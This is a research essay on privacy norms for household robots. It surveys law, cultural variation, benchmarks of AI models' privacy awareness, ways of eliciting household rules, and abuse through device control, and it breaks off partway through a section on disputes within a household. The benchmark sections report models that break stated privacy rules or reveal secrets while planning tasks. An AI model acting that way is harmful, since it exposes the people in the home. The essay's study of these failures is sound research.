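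In January 2024, Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system that used AI models to choose tasks for robots in office buildings. The company gave it a "Robot Constitution" that ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. These rules are about injury, and none mentions privacy. In March 2025, the company's researchers presented a way to generate such constitutions from data and let people edit them in plain language. A family could in principle use the same method to write rules about bedrooms and letters, although the researchers were mainly concerned with safety.

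ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, deals with physical hazards, such as a robot falling on someone. BS 8611, a British guide to ethical robot design, recommends that designers consider privacy but doesn't specify which rooms a robot may enter.

Human-rights texts come closest to a worldwide agreement about privacy at home. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) rejects "arbitrary interference" with a person's "privacy, family, home or correspondence". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) made similar wording binding on the states that joined it. These duties apply to governments, not to robots or their manufacturers, although the European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must sometimes protect people from one another. The texts also leave "arbitrary" undefined, and one family may see a grandmother opening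 her grandson's post as interference while another sees it as help.

### Why law cannot stand in for norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that programming the robot with each country's laws would not settle such cases, because a legal act can still violate privacy. They give the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be lawful even though the stranger has good reason to mind.

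Laws about the home can be looser or stricter than the norms of the people who live there. The GDPR mostly leaves a family free to film its own living room, so it gives a robot little guidance on whether to keep filming when a guest starts to cry. China's law on minors generally forbids parents to read their children's diaries, but many do. A robot has to obey the law in both places, but it would still need to know what the family and the guest expect.

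Surveys are a better guide to expectations, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu warn against treating preferences as norms. They quote Nissenbaum's point that norms can contain wisdom but can also reflect "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". If most employers in a city wanted to film their maids' bedrooms, a survey would show this, but that wouldn't make the filming acceptable.

Contextual integrity has a method for judging a practice that breaks an established norm. One asks who gains and who loses, then how the practice affects values such as fairness, and finally whether it serves the purposes of the setting. For a robot that reports on a nanny, the parents gain reassurance, the nanny loses freedom, and the result depends partly on what a home is for. The last step is hard to standardise. The families in Odisha and Chicago who chose different sleeping arrangements also seemed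 to disagree about what family life should achieve. The home is also the nanny's workplace, which has its own purposes.

### A shared norm with different interpretations

In *Ethical pluralism and global information ethics* (2006), the philosopher Charles Ess argued that a norm can be universal even if cultures interpret, apply and justify it differently. He borrowed the idea from Aristotle, who noted that we call a person, a diet and a complexion "healthy" in different senses that all relate to health. Ess thought data privacy worked similarly. Western countries tended to justify it by individual autonomy, while China placed more weight on the needs of online commerce.

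Two families might agree that a newly married couple deserve some privacy at night. One gives them a room with a lock, while the other has no spare room, so everyone else turns to the wall and pretends to be asleep. Both families are respecting the couple, but a robot that knew only the shared norm couldn't tell whether it was allowed in the room.

Critics can say that such a norm is too vague to be useful, which is also the problem with Altman's broad definition of privacy. Ess could answer that even a vague norm rules out some conduct. No interpretation of respect for the couple would let a robot film them for a relative's amusement. But some disagreements may not be about how to interpret the norm. The Chinese father who used a camera to supervise his son's studies may have doubted that the norm applied to children.

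If Ess is right, developers have more reason to share a procedure than a list of rules. A robot could start by assuming that people in every home want some limits on access, and then find out which limits each family sets.

### Four arguments for uniformity

A single standard would make robots more predictable for guests, who rarely know the settings of devices in other people's homes. If every robot left the room when visitors arrived, for example, guests wouldn't have to ask. But a predictable rule can still be wrong for a particular guest. A rule that let robots film anyone who is fully dressed would let them film the hair of a woman who has taken off her headscarf.

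Standardising the signals might help more. Every robot could use the same light to show that a camera is on, and the same spoken notice to warn that an operator is about to connect. Guests could then cover up, change the subject or leave, whatever the household's rules were.

Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. A laboratory could check in an afternoon whether a robot stays out of bathrooms, but it couldn't learn every customer's unwritten customs. The objection is that a robot could pass every test and still offend the family that bought it.

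A common procedure can be tested too. The laboratory could invent 100 households with different rules and count how often the robot learned, remembered and obeyed each rule. This would take more work than checking one rule about bathrooms, and it would still miss customs the laboratory hadn't thought of.

A child, a guest or a live-in worker usually can't change the robot's settings, so rules set by the household may mainly protect the person with the app. Askell and colleagues think firm rules make most sense when mistakes are severe, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. All three could apply to a maid's bedroom, where an employer who wants to look inside has good reason to invent an excuse.

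A privacy rule can hurt the person it is meant to protect. Some domestic workers in Jordan valued recordings as proof of their good conduct, and a worldwide rule requiring all video to be deleted within a minute would take that proof away. One answer is to let the protected person, but not the robot's owner, waive the rule. If a rule kept robots out of a domestic worker's room, for example, she could still invite one in, although her employer might pressure her to do so.

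A robot that follows one standard in every home avoids some stereotyping, because it doesn't need to guess a family's religion from a prayer mat. But the developer who sets that standard could easily mistake American habits for neutral ones and apply them to everybody.

A common procedure largely avoids both problems, because the robot can ask the same questions in Riyadh and Rotterdam. But someone has to choose the questions, and a developer who has never lived with a household altar may not think to ask about one.

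### A strict default in three invented homes

A strict default seems safest on a robot's first day in a new home, when it knows nothing about the family. The table below lists five rules that could make up such a default.

The three households are made up. In a villa in Riyadh, a woman is entertaining friends, who have taken off their headscarves in the sitting room. A couple live in a one-room flat with a separate bathroom. In the third home, two parents, a grandmother and two small children sleep in one bedroom by choice, although the house has other bedrooms.

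| Rule | Riyadh villa | One-room flat | Family that sleeps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms | Has no effect in the sitting room | Closes the whole flat | Closes the room at night, and also by day when the children play there |
| Leave if anyone is not fully dressed | Misses uncovered hair | Leaves the robot with nowhere to go | Works |
| Never identify people by their faces | Stops the robot from recognising the host's brother-in-law | Causes little trouble | Causes little trouble |
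| Never read papers or screens | Works | Works | Works |
| Never tell one person what another is doing | Prevents a warning that a man is coming in | Causes little trouble | Prevents a warning that a child has got up |

In Riyadh, the default protects too little. The women are fully dressed by the robot's definition, so it may bring in the coffee, and a male remote operator may see their hair. The developer could count uncovered hair as undress everywhere, but then a robot in Oslo would have to leave almost every occupied room.

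The women would also want to know if the host's brother-in-law was about to walk in. To warn them, the robot would have to recognise him and tell them where he was, but two of its privacy rules forbid this.

In the one-room flat, the robot is useless until the couple change the first rule to let it into the main room. The changed rule can then conflict with the second. When one of them starts to undress, the robot has to leave, but the only other room is the bathroom, which is still off limits. It could turn its cameras to the wall instead, but only if the developer had planned for homes where the robot has no other room to go to.

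The family that sleeps together faces a more dangerous problem if the four-year-old gets up at three in the morning and tries to open the front door. The robot should wake a parent, but it isn't allowed to enter the bedroom or tell anyone what the child is doing. The developer could add an exception for emergencies, but would then have to decide which rule takes priority.

OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. This is often sensible for a chatbot, which can do harm by giving the wrong answer, but a robot that stood still while a child went into the street would be making a serious mistake. Developers therefore need to rank a robot's rules in advance or give it a cautious action that satisfies both conflicting rules, such as blocking the door and sounding an alarm.

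The rule against reading papers and screens works in all three homes, because the robot can follow it without knowing anyone's religion, age or relationship to anyone else, although a family that wants its post sorted will find it annoying. Such rules are good candidates for a worldwide default, and much better ones than rules about rooms and clothing.

### What smart-home designers say about universal rules

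People who build smart-home devices have already met some of these problems. For *From Rights to Rites* (2026), Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues interviewed 33 people who had worked on Amazon Alexa, Google Nest and Microsoft's platform for connected devices. Nineteen were designers or user researchers, ten were developers, and four had product or research roles. The interviews took place between February and April 2025, mostly in India and the UK.

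The interviewees repeatedly described situations where company policy and technical standards did not settle what was appropriate. The researchers report that cultural differences "made universal rules brittle". The same offer of help could seem caring or intrusive, depending on the circumstances. Teams responded by asking permission before giving a device more independence. One interviewee said of new automatic features, "You don't jump levels without letting people say no." Teams also adjusted the tone and timing, and made the device's actions reversible.

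Designers still worked within fixed requirements. One said that "how it shows up at home is a design decision", even when the rule is fixed. Another described softening the recording announcements that policy required so that they would not interrupt a conversation. This may be polite, but it is risky because a guest who is about to confide in a friend needs the announcement to interrupt her.

Some teams also treated a user's long silence as a sign of discomfort. This clue is useful but ambiguous, since parents can mistake a nanny's silence for consent.

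The interviews provide more support for a common procedure than for a universal list, but the evidence is indirect. Vishwarupe and colleagues studied how professionals explain their own work, so the interviews can't show whether households were happier with the results. All the interviewees worked for very large companies, and their products mostly don't move on their own.

### How well AI models apply a built-in standard

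Any standard is useful only if the robot follows it. Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on more than 400 scenarios in homes, offices and other places. Their benchmark, EAPrivacy, describes each scene in a formal planning language, with simulated sights and sounds such as several people talking at a table. It has four parts:

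- **Finding a sensitive object.** The model had to pick out something like a passport among 3 to 30 ordinary items. On average, the models found it 63.9% of the time with three other items and 52.0% with 30. They also flagged many harmless objects.
- **Adapting to a change in the room.** The model had to choose the most appropriate of three actions, for example when a meeting started in a room it was about to clean. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 59%. Three models scored 18%, which is worse than guessing.
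- **Inferring a secret during a task.** The model might see someone hide a present on a desk and then receive an order to move everything off it. The models' plans disturbed or revealed the private item in 71% to 98% of trials.
- **Overriding privacy in an emergency.** The model had to put safety first, for example after hearing a cry for help from a neighbour's flat. Most models did well, and GPT-5 chose the right one of two actions every time.

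In the hidden present scenario, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting picked an action that protected the secret every time it was given three to choose from, but violated the secret in 78% of trials when it had to write its own plan. A developer who tested only whether a model could recognise the right answer would badly overestimate how well its own plans would protect privacy.

The test may have caused some of the errors. In the first part, 14 of the 16 models sometimes took "sensitive" to mean dangerous or fragile, which is a reasonable reading, and listed knives or glass cups. Shen and colleagues also based the correct answers on American norms and used only five raters, all with PhD-level education. Where those raters disagreed about an action, the models' ratings were more uniform. A robot might therefore be confident about questions on which families differ.

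*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that worked from images. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned actions in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 tasks. Every scene had an acceptable and an unacceptable way to reach the goal, and the instructions did not mention the norm that distinguished them. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%.

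The researchers then repeated the scenes, first with a general reminder, such as one to follow traffic rules, and then with the specific rule. Two of the tasks were about privacy in a friend's house. In one, the friend asks for help finding his ball, which is in someone's bedroom with the door open. In the other, the visitor is thirsty and has to ask before taking a drink.

| | No hint | General reminder | Specific rule |
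|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks: followed the norm | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| All tasks: followed the norm and reached the goal | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Bedroom: followed the norm | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Bedroom: followed the norm and reached the goal | 0.7% | 6.0% | 47.3% |
| Drink: followed the norm | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Drink: followed the norm and reached the goal | 34.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% |

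Without a hint, the models respected the privacy of the bedroom in one of 150 trials. This result probably exaggerates how badly they behaved, because some people would take the friend's request as permission to go in. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a universal standard. But it is harder to excuse the models for breaking the rule in more than a quarter of trials after the researchers had stated it.

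When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro general norms retrieved from a collection of more than 150,000, its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. When they described the relevant details of the scene instead, it rose to 67.1%. They conclude that failing to detect what matters in a scene is a bigger problem for models than gaps in their knowledge of norms.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The bedroom task's description also included an instruction to consider whether to enter, which comes close to stating the rule.

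Both benchmarks used simulations, and newer models may do better. For now, a developer should not rely on a model's judgment alone to enforce a fixed rule. Separate software could stop the robot at a bedroom door regardless of the model's plan. It would be much harder to write software that recognised a private letter or determined which people in a sitting room may see a woman without her scarf.

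## Can a robot learn each household's rules by asking?

If AI models respect a bedroom's privacy far more often when researchers state the rule, a home robot might also do better when the people it lives with tell it their rules. Elicitation means finding out those rules by asking people, showing them examples or learning from their corrections. No family has time to answer every question a robot could ask, so a developer has to choose the questions carefully.

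### Too many rules to ask about

A map of three rooms came to 1,152 cases, and rules about what a robot may tell people involve even more. Ten types of information, eight possible recipients, six places where the robot might speak and four times of day would make 1,920 combinations. If the information could be about any of four residents, there would be 7,680. At ten seconds an answer, one person would need more than 21 hours to get through them, and the answers still wouldn't cover which rooms the robot could enter or what it could touch.

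Survey researchers have the same problem. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) combined eight devices, eight recipients, nine types of information and 13 conditions, which makes 7,488 possible flows. They dropped the ones that made no sense, such as a refrigerator sending out its owner's heart rate, and were left with 3,840. They divided these among 1,731 American adults to rate, whereas a robot in a household of four would have at most four people to ask. Every question was about the device's owner, so covering spouses, children and guests as well would require even more questions.

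Most combinations don't need their own question. If two of the ten types of information concern health and three of the eight recipients are visitors, the rule "don't discuss anyone's health with visitors" covers 576 of the 7,680 combinations. But the rule is wrong for some of them, such as when the visitor is a paramedic. A robot therefore needs a few broad rules from the household and a way to find the exceptions.

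### Interviews and maps

The most obvious method is to interview the household when the robot arrives. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) gives a language model a message limit and examples of the tasks a kitchen and home robot will face. The model asks focused questions and stops when it has learned enough. A second prompt turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold, never hot."

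An interview can capture rules people know they have and facts the robot could not see, such as which visitor is the wife's brother. It also works before the robot has made any mistakes. But it misses whatever nobody thinks to mention. The prompt in this system lists food, drinks, brands, social context and time of day as suggested topics, so a developer would have to add bedrooms, letters and guests. Rewriting answers as firm directives can also distort what people meant, for example if "we usually keep the study shut" becomes "never enter the study". The interview may take only a few minutes, but the family has to describe its private arrangements to the robot before it has done anything useful for them.

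Marking rooms and objects on a map takes less explanation. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) reports that participants worried about privacy, and it recommends settings that control what robots can do and where they can go. A map is easy to check because anyone can see that, for example, the home office is closed to the robot, and ordinary software can enforce that limit.

A simple map leaves out who is in the room and why the robot is going in, and it also works badly for things that move. If a girl marks her bookshelf as off limits and then takes her diary to the sofa, the mark no longer covers the diary. A robot could attach the rule to the diary instead, but it would then have to recognise and keep track of the family's belongings. The mark can also reveal something private, since a drawer that one person has closed to the robot may interest others who can open the map.

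### Judging example scenes

Many people find it easier to judge a particular scene than to state a rule. A robot could describe a few scenes, ask what it should do in each, and use the answers to predict what the person would want in others. In *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models make such predictions.

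The researchers wrote 50 scenes of home life in which a robot picks up private information. The scenes varied in nine ways, including who was present, how they were related, and whether the robot overheard a conversation or saw a screen. In an online survey, 450 people in the United States each read three scenes and answered 15 questions about each. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the robot should tell people it had collected data, and others had several options, such as whether it should delete the data immediately, after a set period, or never. Ten language models answered the same questions.

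Six of the ten models chose the protective option on every yes-or-no question. Their answers matched people's 87% of the time because most people wanted protection too. Since the models' answers never varied, this match is not evidence that they can adapt to a particular person's preferences.

The F1 score shows this. For an answer such as "protect", it combines precision (how often the model was right when it gave that answer) with recall (how often the model gave that answer when the person did). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so the score is low if either is low. A model that always answers "protect" has a precision of about 0.87 and a recall of 1, so its F1 for that answer is 0.93. Its F1 for the other answer is 0 because it never gives that answer. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, about 0.46. All six models scored this.

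Sullivan and colleagues then gave the models one participant's choices about one scene as an example, along with that person's rating of the scene's sensitivity and scores on a privacy questionnaire. The models had to predict the same person's choices in the other two scenes. For OpenAI's o3, macro F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.71. It reached only 0.53 when o3 had the questionnaire scores and sensitivity ratings but no example of the person's choices.

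The share of o3's yes-or-no answers that matched people's rose only slightly, from 86.8% to 87.5%, but o3 got better at recognising when someone wanted less protection than usual. That is useful for a home robot, because a strict default already suits people who want more protection.

These scores may overstate how much the models understood. In 90% of cases, Grok 3 repeated the yes-or-no answers from the example. People tend to be consistent, so a short program that copied their earlier answers might do nearly as well. Copying fails when two scenes differ in a way that matters to the person. Grok 3 sometimes chose well without an example but was too permissive after seeing one.

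All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better. Participants answered for characters in a story, not for their own homes. The survey took only about 16 minutes, but it can reveal rules only about the kinds of scene the developer thought to include.

### Asking in the moment

A robot that asks questions while people go about their day doesn't have to guess in advance which situations will come up. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching a robot about household objects, such as who owns a cup and what they drink from it. In a laboratory arranged as a home, 18 people with an average age of 23 put away three sets of five objects while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with the system. With one set they volunteered information, with another the system questioned them afterwards, and with the third it questioned them as they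 worked. The burden ratings run from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

| | Volunteering | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still had to learn | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall what they had been doing | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| People who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 11 |

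There is only weak evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive. Overall workload was about the same in all three conditions, though questions seem to have changed the kind of effort involved. Most people preferred to answer while holding the object, but five preferred to finish the task first, so a robot should let people postpone a question.

Asking in the moment captures details that people would struggle to recall in an interview, but it misses rules for situations that haven't happened yet. Asking at a bad time can also disturb people, as when a robot asks someone in the bath whether it may come in. The study concerned ordinary belongings in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how people would feel if a robot asked them about a letter or a prescription at home.

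### Learning from corrections

A robot can also act on its best guess and change its behaviour when someone objects. The household doesn't have to do anything until the robot gets something wrong, and the objections can reveal rules that people didn't know they had. But each mistake affects someone before the robot can learn from it. The harm is trivial if the robot misplaces a mug, but if it tells a father about his daughter's boyfriend, it can't take that back.

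*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of simulated household robots, sets a sensible rule for unclear instructions. The robot may make one attempt that is low-risk and easy to undo. It must ask before it throws something away, changes a device's settings or touches anything private.

Corrections are also easy to misread. If a woman shouts "Not now!" as the robot opens the bedroom door, she may mean that it should stay out for the next five minutes, whenever she is in there, or whenever the door is closed. The robot should leave at once, ask later when it should stay out, and then repeat the full rule back to her. One participant in the EgoAsk study complained that the system said only that it had remembered the answer, and asked, "What did you remember?"

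Some mistakes never get corrected. The family may not find out what the robot told a neighbour, and a guest or nanny may be too polite or too worried to object.

### When is a question worth asking?

A simple rule is for the robot to ask when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the burden of the question. In the table, one question has a burden of 1, and the other numbers are invented.

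| What the robot is about to do | Chance that it is wrong | Harm if it is wrong | Expected harm | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a mug in the nearest cupboard | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| Vacuum the empty living room | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | No |
| Lift the papers on a desk to dust it | 20% | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Read an open letter to see whose it is | 5% | 100 | 5 | Yes |

The robot is most likely to be wrong about the mug, but a mistake there matters too little to justify bothering anyone. It should ask about the letter even if it is 95% sure. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to a program that guessed whether an email called for a calendar entry. The program did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, depending on how likely it was that the user wanted an entry and how much each choice could help or harm.

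The simple test assumes that the answer will be right. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) drop that assumption for a simulated robot that has failed at a task and must decide whether to act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong one 11, and asking first adds 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. Under these conditions, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. At 40%, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, while at 80% it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking.

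With the same penalties, a robot using the simple test would ask whenever it was less than 70% sure. At 65%, asking would be a mistake, because the penalty is 5.0 for asking and 4.5 for acting. People's answers about household rules can be wrong too, for instance when a husband guesses what his wife would mind.

A bigger difficulty is that the robot has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Pathak and Krishna tested six open models and found that their stated confidence had no relation to whether they were correct. The models also did not ask less often when a question cost four times as much. In some cases, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of a list to the start almost stopped the models from choosing it. A developer who asks a model "How sure are you?" and puts its reply into the formula will get a precise but meaningless result.

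*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) has software, rather than the model, decide what the robot does. The software prompts the model about an instruction several times and combines the replies into probabilities that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. It adjusts those probabilities using household instructions for which the right response is known, then chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot acts when the probability that it is clear is above about 95%, refuses when it is below 40% and asks in between.

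Three small models using this method carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in Derner's tests. On household instructions, the method's average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods, including one that told the model the penalties. The tests used written instructions, so they don't show that a robot could estimate its chance of error from what it sees, such as a half-open door.

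Derner's scheme gives a penalty of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out. The same reasoning applies to privacy. If a man tells the robot to open his wife's post, asking him whether he is sure doesn't protect her privacy, so the robot should refuse or ask his wife.

The test also needs a number for harm, and Derner says that the numbers he uses express a preference, not an estimate. Someone who considers a glimpse of uncovered hair trivial will set that number low, and the robot will rarely ask about it. The burden of a question also varies. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) sets the penalty for interrupting highest just after the robot has asked something, then lowers it over time. This would stop a robot from asking ten questions in a row about one desk.

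On the other hand, the simple test undervalues questions whose answers the robot can reuse. If an action has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 2, the expected harm is 0.2, less than the burden of asking. But if the robot repeats it every week for a year and nobody corrects it, the expected harm adds up to 10.4.

Developers should be careful about how they score robots that ask questions. *PACT* (2026) divides the share of steps on which the robot helped correctly by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question on every other step scores 0.60, while one that is right 70% of the time and never asks scores 0.70. This may be reasonable for fetching tools, but it is flawed for privacy because it counts opening the wrong letter and bringing the wrong cup as equal mistakes.

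### Following a rule and discovering one

Current models are quite good at following a household's rule once it has been stated. Kim and colleagues built a simulated home in which an AI model controls a robot that can talk, knock, move around, and pick up and hand over objects. Simulated residents react to what the robot does. The test has 750 scored episodes in six editions, each covering a week. Where possible, software checks results such as who is holding a bowl at the end, and a language model judges what the robot said.

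One edition follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The robot receives the family's rules in advance, such as serving elders before children. Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 each passed 87% of the 100 episodes. GPT-6 Astra passed 85%, and the much older GPT-4o passed 37%.

A model might pass by relying on prior knowledge of Korean customs. To test this, the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by putting children before elders. Across seven models, 57 attempts at these episodes had passed under the original rules, and 56 of them passed again under the reversed rules. GPT-5.6 Sol handed an elder an object with both hands when the rule required it, and with one hand when the rule was reversed. The only failure occurred because Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowed calls by repeatedly searching its memory, which doesn't suggest that it was favoring the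 real custom.

The figure of 56 out of 57 leaves out episodes that the models had already failed, so it is not a general success rate. Kim and colleagues also point out that the edition covers only one family's customs. Still, the result suggests that a family whose habits differ from its neighbours' can override a model's assumptions by telling the model about those habits.

A family can state its rule in one sentence, but a robot would find it much harder to work out the rule by watching. Suppose it sees a grandfather receive his soup first three times. The family may be serving the oldest person first, or the men, or the guest, or whoever sits nearest the kitchen. All these rules fit what the robot saw, but they lead to different serving orders when a grandmother comes to stay.

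Privacy rules are especially hard to learn by watching, because many of them concern things that people don't do. If nobody opens the envelope on the dresser, the robot can't tell whether opening it is forbidden or whether nobody has needed to.

Even a stated rule can be hard to apply when it involves a secret. In the three editions about ordinary households, models passed 87% of the episodes that tested memory of people's preferences and routines, but only 66% of those that required working out what someone else knew or believed. In one episode, Margaret has told the robot in confidence that an old friend plans to stay. Her husband, Arthur, asks it to get out the blue guest towel if a friend is coming, and to put the towel away if not. Either action would tell Arthur whether to expect a guest, so the robot has to leave the towel where it is. GPT-4o didn't mention the visit aloud, but it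 carried the towel to the living room.

### What people leave out, and what a question gives away

A serious objection to asking is that people can't list the rules they follow automatically. One EgoAsk participant said that the usual place and use of a laptop were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own," but a specific question prompted the participant to mention them. The system bases such questions on the tasks a robot might do with an object. A model generates two possible answers to each question and predicts how each would change what the robot does.

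The same technique could keep a robot from prying. Before it dusts a desk, it needs to ask whether it may lift the papers, because the answer changes what it does, but it doesn't need to ask what the papers are. However, the technique depends on the model generating the right tasks. Some expectations, such as that a visitor won't stand in a doorway and stare, are so basic that the model may omit them and the family may not think to mention them.

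People's answers also depend on what they imagine when they hear the question. In *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2017), Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues ran four online studies with animated videos of a remotely operated robot. In the first, 64 people watched the same video of the robot opening a refrigerator and looking inside. Some had read that the operator was their sister, who wanted to see the remodelled kitchen, and others that she was a home appraiser they had never met. People were clearly more comfortable with the sister.

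In the fourth study, 65 people imagined that a party guest who couldn't attend was looking around their home through the robot. The robot looked in a desk drawer, saw a messy bedroom with underwear in it, picked up a family photo and made eye contact. People worried more on all four measures of concern when the guest was a stranger than when he was a close friend. Forty-five people ranked the drawer scene the most worrying.

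These people may have been consistent, because in Nissenbaum's theory, sending the same information to a different recipient creates a different flow of information. A question like "May the robot open drawers?" is too vague, since one person might picture a machine working alone and another might picture a stranger controlling it. The robot should tell people who will be able to see through its cameras, and ask again if that changes.

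People watched all the videos twice, with a different operator each time, and were less worried the second time about the operator handling their belongings. Rueben and colleagues think people simply got used to it. If so, a robot that keeps asking may get more permissive answers because people have become less wary.

A question can also do harm before anyone answers it. If the robot asks a man whether to keep his job application secret from his wife, and she overhears from the next room, the secret is already out. Couples who avoid discussing privacy to keep the peace may not want a robot to raise it. One remedy is to ask every adult the same questions during set-up, privately and on their own phones, so that no question implies suspicion. This does not settle whose answer should count when they disagree.

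### Keeping the rules secret

A household's rules can reveal more than its recordings. A hacker or a jealous partner who read "Don't tell Dad about the clinic" or "leave the bottom drawer shut" would know exactly where to look, without having to search hours of video. A rule that bars male operators whenever a particular woman is at home suggests her religion and, if the robot logs each time it applies the rule, when she comes and goes.

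EgoAsk stores each answer along with whom it concerns, where it came from and when the system learned it. These details help when someone corrects a rule, but they also make the record more sensitive. One participant wanted the information processed locally and "not uploaded to the company's databases." In the study, the glasses streamed video to a server, and OpenAI's GPT-5 interpreted the answers. A home version that worked the same way would need video of much of its users' day, filmed from their point of view, to learn what they keep private.

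*Towards Natural Language Environment* argues that small AI models could let home robots work entirely offline. That would keep a household's rules private from the company, though not from other people in the house. But the robot might follow the rules less well. In the Seollal edition of LUDIUS, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, passed 62% of episodes, 25 percentage points below the best models. A developer could reduce the number of mistakes by using ordinary software inside the robot to enforce simple rules, such as staying out of closed rooms.

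The robot can also store less by leaving out the reasons for rules. It needs to know that it mustn't open the bottom drawer, but not that the drawer contains letters from a fertility clinic. However, reasons help the robot decide when to make an exception. If the robot knows only that it mustn't tell a woman's father where she goes on Tuesdays, it can't judge whether to tell him when she fails to come home and he is about to call the police. She could add an exception for emergencies herself, provided the robot asks whether she wants one when she sets the rule.

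## Whose answer counts when people in a household disagree?

A robot that privately asks every adult in a home the same questions will sometimes get incompatible answers. A husband may want it to record the living room when his wife does not. In many smart homes, the person who controls the app gets their way without discussion, so "the household's rules" may be the rules of whoever set up the device.

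### Who chooses the settings?

In *We Just Use What They Give Us* (2021), Koshy, Park and colleagues distinguish "pilot users", who introduce new functions to a smart home, from "passenger users", who don't. Their survey and interviews suggest that most homes reflect the pilot's values, and that passengers find it harder to fit the devices into their daily lives. One user quoted in *Control in Context* (2026) said his wife couldn't change the routines he added in one device's app.

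Paying for a device is one way to gain control of it. *Enabling Multi-user Controls in Smart Home Devices* (Jang, Chhabra and Prasad, 2017) described devices that one relative bought and linked to their own account, although the whole family used them. Most devices at the time gave each person either full access or none.

Technical skill can give someone more say over a device than paying for it does. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) defines a "primary user" as someone who owns, installs and manages the devices, but one person may not do all three. If a mother buys a robot and her 19-year-old son sets it up, he may control what it films. Earlier research cited by He et al. shows that the installer generally sets the terms of use.

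Beliefs about gender affect who installs a smart home system. In *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes* (2020), men rated the women they lived with as less able and less willing to configure a home system than women did. Men also expected other men to manage a system alone more often than women would, while women expected no difference. These findings reflect opinions rather than measured skill, but such opinions can still determine who gets the administrator's password.

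Smart homes also tend to reproduce existing relations between parents and children, according to research reviewed in *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022). In Jordan, where earlier interviews described the father as head of the household, an activist quoted in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* said privacy was "governed by whatever the household considered acceptable". A robot that learned household rules only from its owner would also reproduce existing relations in the home.

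### When control becomes abuse

Some people use control of a home's devices to frighten or trap a partner. For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed three victims of domestic abuse and 17 people who support victims in the United States. The interviews covered 39 cases involving connected devices, including cameras, location trackers, thermostats and lights. Victims struggled to prove what was happening because the devices rarely showed signs of misuse. For those still living with the abuser, stopping it was "all but impossible".

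The researchers looked for people who had seen this kind of abuse, so the interviews don't show how common it is. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) reports a German survey in which 175 professionals at shelters and counselling services estimated that about half the women they had seen in the previous four weeks had suffered some form of digital abuse. Abusers mostly signed in to the woman's accounts or used her phone. Hidden trackers and spyware were much rarer. These findings are rough because the professionals were estimating, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

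Both studies suggest that an abuser with ordinary access often needs no hacking skills. A home robot would give an abuser a camera that can follow someone from room to room. Developers can't reliably exclude abusers, because a worried husband and a controlling one may choose the same settings.

Giving the victim a way to change the settings can put her in danger. If a wife blocks her husband's access and the app notifies him, he learns that she is resisting. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* therefore advises readers to plan for their safety before changing any settings. A fixed rule has an advantage because the robot can refuse his request without revealing whether she asked it to.

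### One dispute and four ways to decide it

Suppose a couple's three-year-old son has fallen twice in the living room, and the husband wants the robot he bought to record the room every evening. His wife doesn't want to be recorded. Her sister is staying for a week. When the robot asks the sister in front of the couple, she says she doesn't mind.

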